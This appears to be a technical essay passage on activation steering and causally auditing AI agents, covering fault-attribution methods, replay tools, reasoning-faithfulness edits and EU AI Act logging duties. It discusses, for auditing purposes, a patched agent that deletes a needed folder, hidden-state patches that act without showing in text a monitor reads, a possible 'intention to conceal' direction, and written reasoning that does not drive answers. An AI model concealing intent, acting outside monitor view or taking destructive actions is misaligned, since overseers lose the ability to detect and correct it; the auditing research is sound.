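Comparing gates shows which rule works best, but not how much difference steering makes at a particular kind of token. The random baseline could also be used to estimate that difference, because it randomly decides whether to steer at each token. With 300 test prompts, three random seeds and up to 128 tokens per continuation, one setting can contain over 100,000 of these random decisions.

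An analyst could group the tokens by a property measured just before each coin flip, such as low alignment, and compare the final outcomes after steered and unsteered tokens within each group. The difference is a blip effect with random steering continuing afterwards. The analyst could also use the same coin flips to estimate the effect on fluency, and then look for tokens where steering helps a lot and barely reduces fluency.

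When a fair coin flip decides whether to steer each token, the average effect of a single flip is hard to detect because all the flips in a continuation share one outcome. Suppose that steering every token would shift the outcome by one standard deviation, with each token contributing equally. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this full effect needs about 16 steered and 16 unsteered continuations. Detecting the average effect of a single flip takes about 31 times as many continuations as there are flips in each one. For 128-token continuations, that is roughly 4,000 with a flip for each token, or 250 with a flip for each block of 16 tokens.

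The controller's gate is also random, so an analyst could use its logs wherever the steering probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The memoryless gate is deterministic, so its logs can't be used this way.

### Counting the cost

Separate averages for control and quality can hide how often steering achieves both. If 80 per cent of steered sentences have the desired property and 20 per cent are garbled, the share that have the property and are readable could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. The study of verb tense and aspect in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* avoids this problem by counting a success only when a sentence has the intended form and isn't degenerate. A sentence is degenerate if it lacks a verb or repeats itself excessively.

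When the models could write any sentence, steering the tense succeeded by this measure 94 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 96 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering aspect (for example, from "drives" to "is driving") succeeded 66 and 51 per cent of the time. The worst result was 18 per cent, when the model had to follow examples in the prompt. Each figure is the best from a search over layers and strengths, so the figures would probably be somewhat lower on a new set of sentences. A stricter measure in the same study also requires that steering the tense not change the aspect, and vice versa.

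Safety steering usually improves the responses to some requests and worsens the responses to others. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that steering every response raises the refusal rate for harmful requests from 60 to 95 per cent but lowers accuracy on the others by 2 percentage points. Out of 100,000 requests, steering prevents 35 harmful answers and adds about 2,000 wrong ones. A company may still think this worthwhile if the harmful answers are bad enough, but to decide, it needs to average both effects over its own mix of requests. The same calculation would show how many wrong answers it could avoid by steering only the requests that look suspicious.

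### When help partway through a run does not carry over

Steering can help from one starting point and do serious damage from another. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, built a vector from five reasoning models' own attempts at mathematics problems. For each model, they took the average activation in attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit and subtracted the average for all other attempts. They then steered each model throughout its answers to four sets of competition problems. The strength is a fraction of the hidden state's length, and the last two columns give accuracy in per cent:

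| Model | Strength | Unsteered | Steered throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The two models that lost most of their accuracy were also steered the most strongly, so we can't tell from the table whether the steering strength or the model was responsible.

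Lu and colleagues had chosen these strengths because they worked well in a different test. For the first model, they took one wrong, unfinished or overlong attempt at each of 256 other problems. They cut each attempt off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its length and let the model continue with or without steering. Steering raised the share of correct continuations from 26.6 to 66.0 per cent. This was the best result from 78 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination had 512 continuations, so luck can explain only a small part of the 39-point gain.

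The same vector, at the same layer and strength, therefore added 39 points in one test and removed 42 in the other. The full runs also used different problems and a lower sampling temperature than the continuations, and had a limit of 38,912 tokens instead of 12,288.

The selection of attempts probably matters most. Lu and colleagues built the first model's vector from 2,048 attempts, of which 914 were correct within the limit of 8,192 tokens, 913 were correct but longer, and 221 were wrong. About four fifths of the "other" attempts therefore reached the right answer, but slowly. If the attempts in the continuation test were similar, many unsteered continuations may have failed because they ran out of tokens, and steering may have helped mainly by making the model finish sooner. With a far higher limit, finishing sooner helps little, and it could do harm if the model stops before solving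 the problem.

The benefit of steering from some point in a run therefore doesn't predict the effect of steering from the start. Suppose half of all runs get stuck, and steering from then on raises their success rate from 25 to 65 per cent. The other half succeed 95 per cent of the time without steering. Steering only the stuck runs would raise overall success from 60 to 80 per cent. Steering every run from the start could still lower it to 30 per cent, because the 40-point benefit doesn't measure how steering affects runs that were going well or how many runs would get stuck under steering.

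The vector's effect on single predictions was useful too. Lu and colleagues built the vector mainly for training. An unsteered copy of the model writes an answer, a steered copy predicts each next token of that answer, and the unsteered copy learns to match those predictions. After this training, the unsteered copy scored 71.9 per cent, 4.3 points better than before. The steered copy did badly when it had to continue from its own text, which this training never required.

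An operator couldn't directly apply the rule that the continuation test suggests, because the researchers selected the attempts after seeing how they ended. A quarter of the way through a run, nobody knows that it will fail or take too long. But an operator can see that a run has reached 8,192 tokens without an answer, so a usable regime would be to start steering then. The regime's total effect, compared with never steering, would show whether to adopt it. Blip effects estimated from saved states at that point and a few earlier ones would show whether it is the right time to start.

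## Which effect to measure when auditing

Suppose the company deploys the patched file-server agent anyway, and it deletes a folder that the accounts department needed. The managers want to know whether removing the patch would make such deletions rarer. The accounts department wants to know whether the patch caused this one. The engineers who run the text monitor want to know whether the patch can do harm without leaving any sign in what the agent writes. An auditor needs a different effect for each of them:

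| Question | Effect to measure | Answer for the file-server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would removing the patch lower the rate of harm? | Average total effect | Yes, from 69 to 18 per cent |
| Did the patch cause this deletion? | Counterfactual for one run, with that run's random draws | Yes, in at least 74 per cent of harmful runs |
| Does the patch act without showing in the text? | Effect through the hidden-state channel, with the text held fixed | Yes: harm is 69 per cent with the altered cache and 38 per cent with a rebuilt one |

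The 74 per cent follows from the averages alone. Out of 100 pairs of runs, 69 end in harm with the patch and 18 without it. Even if all 18 are among the 69, the other 51 would have been harmless without the patch, and 51/69 is 74 per cent. The true share could be as high as 100 per cent, depending on the sampler. The average effect is large enough to show that the patch more likely than not caused the harm in a typical harmful run. But if a patch raised harm only from 18 to 30 per cent, the share could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, and the auditor would have to replay the individual run.

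Often nobody has patched the agent, and the auditor instead suspects a state that arose on its own, such as an activation direction that seems to represent an intention to conceal something. The auditor can remove that direction as the intervention. For the first question, they remove it at every step and let the agent run freely, then repeat this with random directions to check that the result is specific to the suspected one. For the third, they keep every word of the transcript, remove the direction only at earlier positions, and see whether the next decision changes. Berg and Kaiser found clear effects of this hidden kind on an arbitrary choice, while *Says Block, Still Acts* found almost none on tool calls, so the auditor can't assume the answer.

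### Causal Agent Replay

In a long run, the auditor also has to find the step that matters. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, a software tool from June 2026, can intervene on any step of a recorded run in five ways:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model,
- force a particular action,
- replace the result that a tool returned,
- edit the history that the agent reads, or
- switch to a different model from that step on.

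The agent then runs freely, so all five measure total effects. None was designed for activations, but a patched model is in effect a different model, so an auditor could use the fifth to test a patch.

Shah applies the first intervention to each step in turn and blames the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment because deciding again at any later step no longer rescues the run.

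Suppose the customer-support agent would decide against the planted refund in 60 of 100 fresh attempts and always carries out its decision. Restarting 100 times at the look-up or at the decision would then prevent 60 refunds, while restarting at the refund call or the confirmation would prevent none. Under the rule, the decision is at fault, although someone skimming the log might blame the refund call because it moved the money.

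The step the rule selects as responsible can depend on how many times the auditor redraws each step. In Mahale's simulated agent, redrawing a tool call that copied the retrieved value changes the outcome about one time in ten. With 20 redraws, we would expect two changes, and the interval would typically include zero, so the rule would select the retrieval. With 100 redraws, we would expect ten changes, enough to exclude zero, so the rule would select the tool call. Auditors should therefore decide the smallest effect that counts before they look at the results.

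### Why two rules blamed different steps in 52 of 60 runs

Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that keeps the original random draws and assigns fault to the step with the largest total effect. Over 60 runs of the simulated agent, Shah's rule assigned fault to the tool call every time, and the other rule assigned it to the retrieval 52 times.

The tool call and the retrieval are both defensible answers. The tool call is the last point at which the outcome could have changed, but the retrieval produced the result that made the difference, which the tool call only passed on. Suppose the file-server agent read an out-of-date list of unused folders and deleted everything on it. An engineer deciding where to add a confirmation prompt would want to know about the deletion command, while one deciding what to repair would want to know about the list.

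In the other eight runs, the tool call probably reversed the retrieved value. The retrieval then scores zero under the original draws, and both rules identify the tool call as the cause. With a copying probability of 0.9, we would expect the two rules to disagree in about 54 of 60 runs. The 52 disagreements therefore reflect a probability that Mahale chose, and we can't use them to predict how often the rules would disagree on real agents. He advises anyone who reports a cause to state which of the two questions they answered.

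### Asking a model to read the transcript

In much of the published work on finding faulty steps, a language model reads the transcript and identifies the step, without any intervention. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent but only 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

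Two papers from late 2026 give more recent figures. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, trace how each step uses the results of earlier ones before asking for a verdict. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, select the steps that contributed to the final result and show the model mainly those. Both compare their methods with simply giving a model the whole transcript. The table shows how often each approach named the exact step, in per cent:

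| Test | Models | Whole transcript | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Luo and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3 | 46.2 |
| Who&When (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 14.7–17.9 | 48.9–52.7 |
| Who&When Pro, with planted errors (Deng and colleagues) | The same three | 68.3–71.7 | 76.3–80.3 |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average (Luo and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.1–1.4 | 21.8–23.6 |

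The best methods now find about half of the annotated steps on Who&When, so the 14 per cent figure is out of date for them. Plain reading has improved less and does especially badly on long transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 39.7 per cent of the steps in the shorter transcripts and 3.5 per cent in the longer ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 to 39 per cent for five proprietary models on long transcripts, but those transcripts averaged 29 steps, compared with about 52 in the full set.

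When GLM-5.2 read whole transcripts, many of its misses were off by only one step. It named the exact step 17.9 per cent of the time but came within one step 46.7 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues' method scored 52.7 and 57.1 per cent on the same measures, so its lead shrinks from 35 points to 10 if we allow an error of one step. Perhaps models often find the right part of the transcript and then miscount. For an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, having a model read the transcript may be more useful than its exact-step score suggests.

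The scores also measure agreement with human annotators, who never reran the agents. The label in Who&When is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later actions are corrected too. Applied literally, this definition could blame a harmless early slip, because a run with every later action corrected would succeed anyway. In practice, three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and discussed the 15 to 30 per cent of each expert's annotations that were uncertain. Because Shah's rule picks the last step that still matters and this label picks the first, a perfect replay method could score badly on Who&When.

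Some of the labels may also be impossible to recover from the logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers couldn't reliably settle at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. They also tested a model that could search the log on their own set of 220 failures. It identified the right step 17 per cent of the time from outputs alone and 30 per cent with the inputs and system details added. Letting it rerun the agent raised this to 33 per cent, a gain of only about seven cases. Their labels follow yet another definition, which assigns the failure to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the error and missed it.

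Zheng and colleagues found that models may have more information about the faulty step than their answers show. On the shorter transcripts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step at most 14.3 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier reading its activations found it 47.6 per cent of the time. But the classifier was trained on labelled transcripts, so it may have learned some of the annotators' habits, such as where in a run they tend to place the blame.

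A transcript reader can still suggest which steps to test by replay. *CARE* (2026) describes such a procedure for customer-service agents in commercial use. Where feasible, engineers replay a failure while separately varying the model, its instructions and its tools. If they can't isolate the cause, they leave it labelled "unknown".

### Project Ariadne's edits to written reasoning

An auditor may also want to know whether an agent's written reasoning produces its answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) defines four edits to a reasoning step: flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise, and swapping cause and effect. These edits change text, not activations. The experiments flipped the logic of the first reasoning step in an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent then regenerated all later steps and its answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the original.

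Khanzadeh counts a violation when a substantial edit to the reasoning leaves the answer nearly the same. The violation rate was 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics. It is unclear how many cases each rate is based on, because he describes 500 queries in one place and 30 audited chains of reasoning in another. In one case he made the agent start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, and its final answer barely changed. He concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning is largely "Reasoning Theater", and that the model answers from memory.

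Khanzadeh's experiment measures the total effect of one edit, and a small total effect doesn't show that the answer is independent of the written reasoning. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. Suppose an agent always answers in line with the end of its reasoning, but corrects a false first step nine times out of ten. Then 90 per cent of the edits would leave the answer unchanged, even though the written reasoning determines it every time.

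To tell whether the model ignored an edited claim or corrected it, an auditor could repeat the edit whenever a later step restores the original claim, much as *Thought Branches* did with resampled sentences. If the answer still didn't change, the model would be much more likely to be ignoring what it had written. The low rate of unchanged answers in mathematics fits either explanation, since a model usually can't recall the result of a new calculation and has less to correct itself with.

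### What a zero effect does not rule out

An audit can miss a real effect because it has too few runs. If an agent does harm in 10 of 100 runs with the suspected internal state and in 10 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points. For rare harms, 300 runs with no bad outcomes are still compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100. The auditor can conclude that the effect is probably smaller than a stated size, and should choose that size according to how much harm would matter.

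More runs would not help with the following errors, because each treats a zero as the answer to a different question:

- **An average of zero does not clear the state in a particular run.** A state that raises harm from 10 to 20 per cent on half of the prompts and lowers it from 20 to 10 per cent on the other half has no average effect, but it could have decided this case.
- **A zero in one run does not show that a step has no influence.** Two paths may have cancelled under that run's random draws, or every redraw may have returned the same action.
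- **A zero with the text held fixed does not clear the text.** The state may have chosen the words that led to the harm, and the auditor has supplied those words in both conditions.
- **A zero with the text left free does not show that the agent ignored the change.** It may have repaired the damage in later steps, and might not do so with a shorter token limit or a different prompt.

A replay can also remove the effect the auditor is looking for. If the company steered its agent early in a run and the auditor restarts from the saved transcript without reapplying that steering, neither condition includes the steering's effect through hidden states, so comparing them will not detect it.

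### Records that make a later audit possible

An auditor can only replay what somebody recorded. Mahale lists twelve requirements, most of which concern the steps of a run. The most important ones for replay, with a final row for claims about internal states, are:

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Exact context at every step, with the tool results | Restarting from the same point |
| The key that generated each random draw | Keeping the noise while changing one step |
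| Token probabilities, or the means to recompute them | Pairing two runs as closely as possible |
| Versions of the model and software, type of processor, numerical precision | Separating a real effect from a change in rounding |
| The files and databases that tools read, and which tools are unsafe to rerun | Restoring the agent's surroundings |
| Model weights, and the layer, position, direction and strength of every patch | Rebuilding the activations and the cache |

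Saving the residual stream of a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer takes about 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes per number, or 13 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 tokens. The tokens and a description of each patch would fit in a small fraction of a megabyte. Keeping these and the weights, then recomputing the activations when someone asks for them, is therefore much more practical, although rounding may make the recomputed values differ slightly. A company that rents a closed model can't do this itself and would depend on the provider to keep the old version.

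Mahale considers the random draws the most urgent item, because recording them is easy if engineers plan for it and impossible afterwards. "Impossible" is slightly too strong for open models, since the method of Ravfogel and colleagues can infer draws that would have produced the saved text. But the method gives a range of possible draws, and different ones may lead to different verdicts on the same run.

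Mahale also asks for an outcome rule that doesn't use a model, so that a judge model's errors don't affect every estimate. No company has yet tried to meet all of his requirements, and his cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

### Explanation and logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains duties to explain decisions and to keep logs, but they start at different times. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain certain decisions that it based on the output of a high-risk AI system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves that date alone but postpones the sections on high-risk systems that contain the logging duty:

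| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Automatic logging (Article 12), for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logging (Article 12), for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that could support one. In practice the right may be narrower, because the July amendment also postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Under the amendment, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A bank that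 began using a credit-scoring agent in 2026 could therefore argue that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86. The file-server agent probably falls outside these rules altogether, because tidying a company's files is not one of the listed uses.

Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation could do this without knowing which retrieval, tool call or internal state changed the outcome, so Article 86 doesn't require a causal account of the system's internal workings either.

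The logging duty alone will not close this gap. Mahale reads Article 12 as setting minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification and otherwise letting providers choose how much detail to log. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless other rules require longer. A European standard on logging was open for comment until August 2026 and may require more, but the draft is not public.

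The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems directly, the power to order companies to retain data and explain those systems. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs after an incident, but it couldn't recover random draws, tool states or steering details that the company never recorded. A company that wants to answer the accounts department's question therefore has to record these before anything goes wrong.
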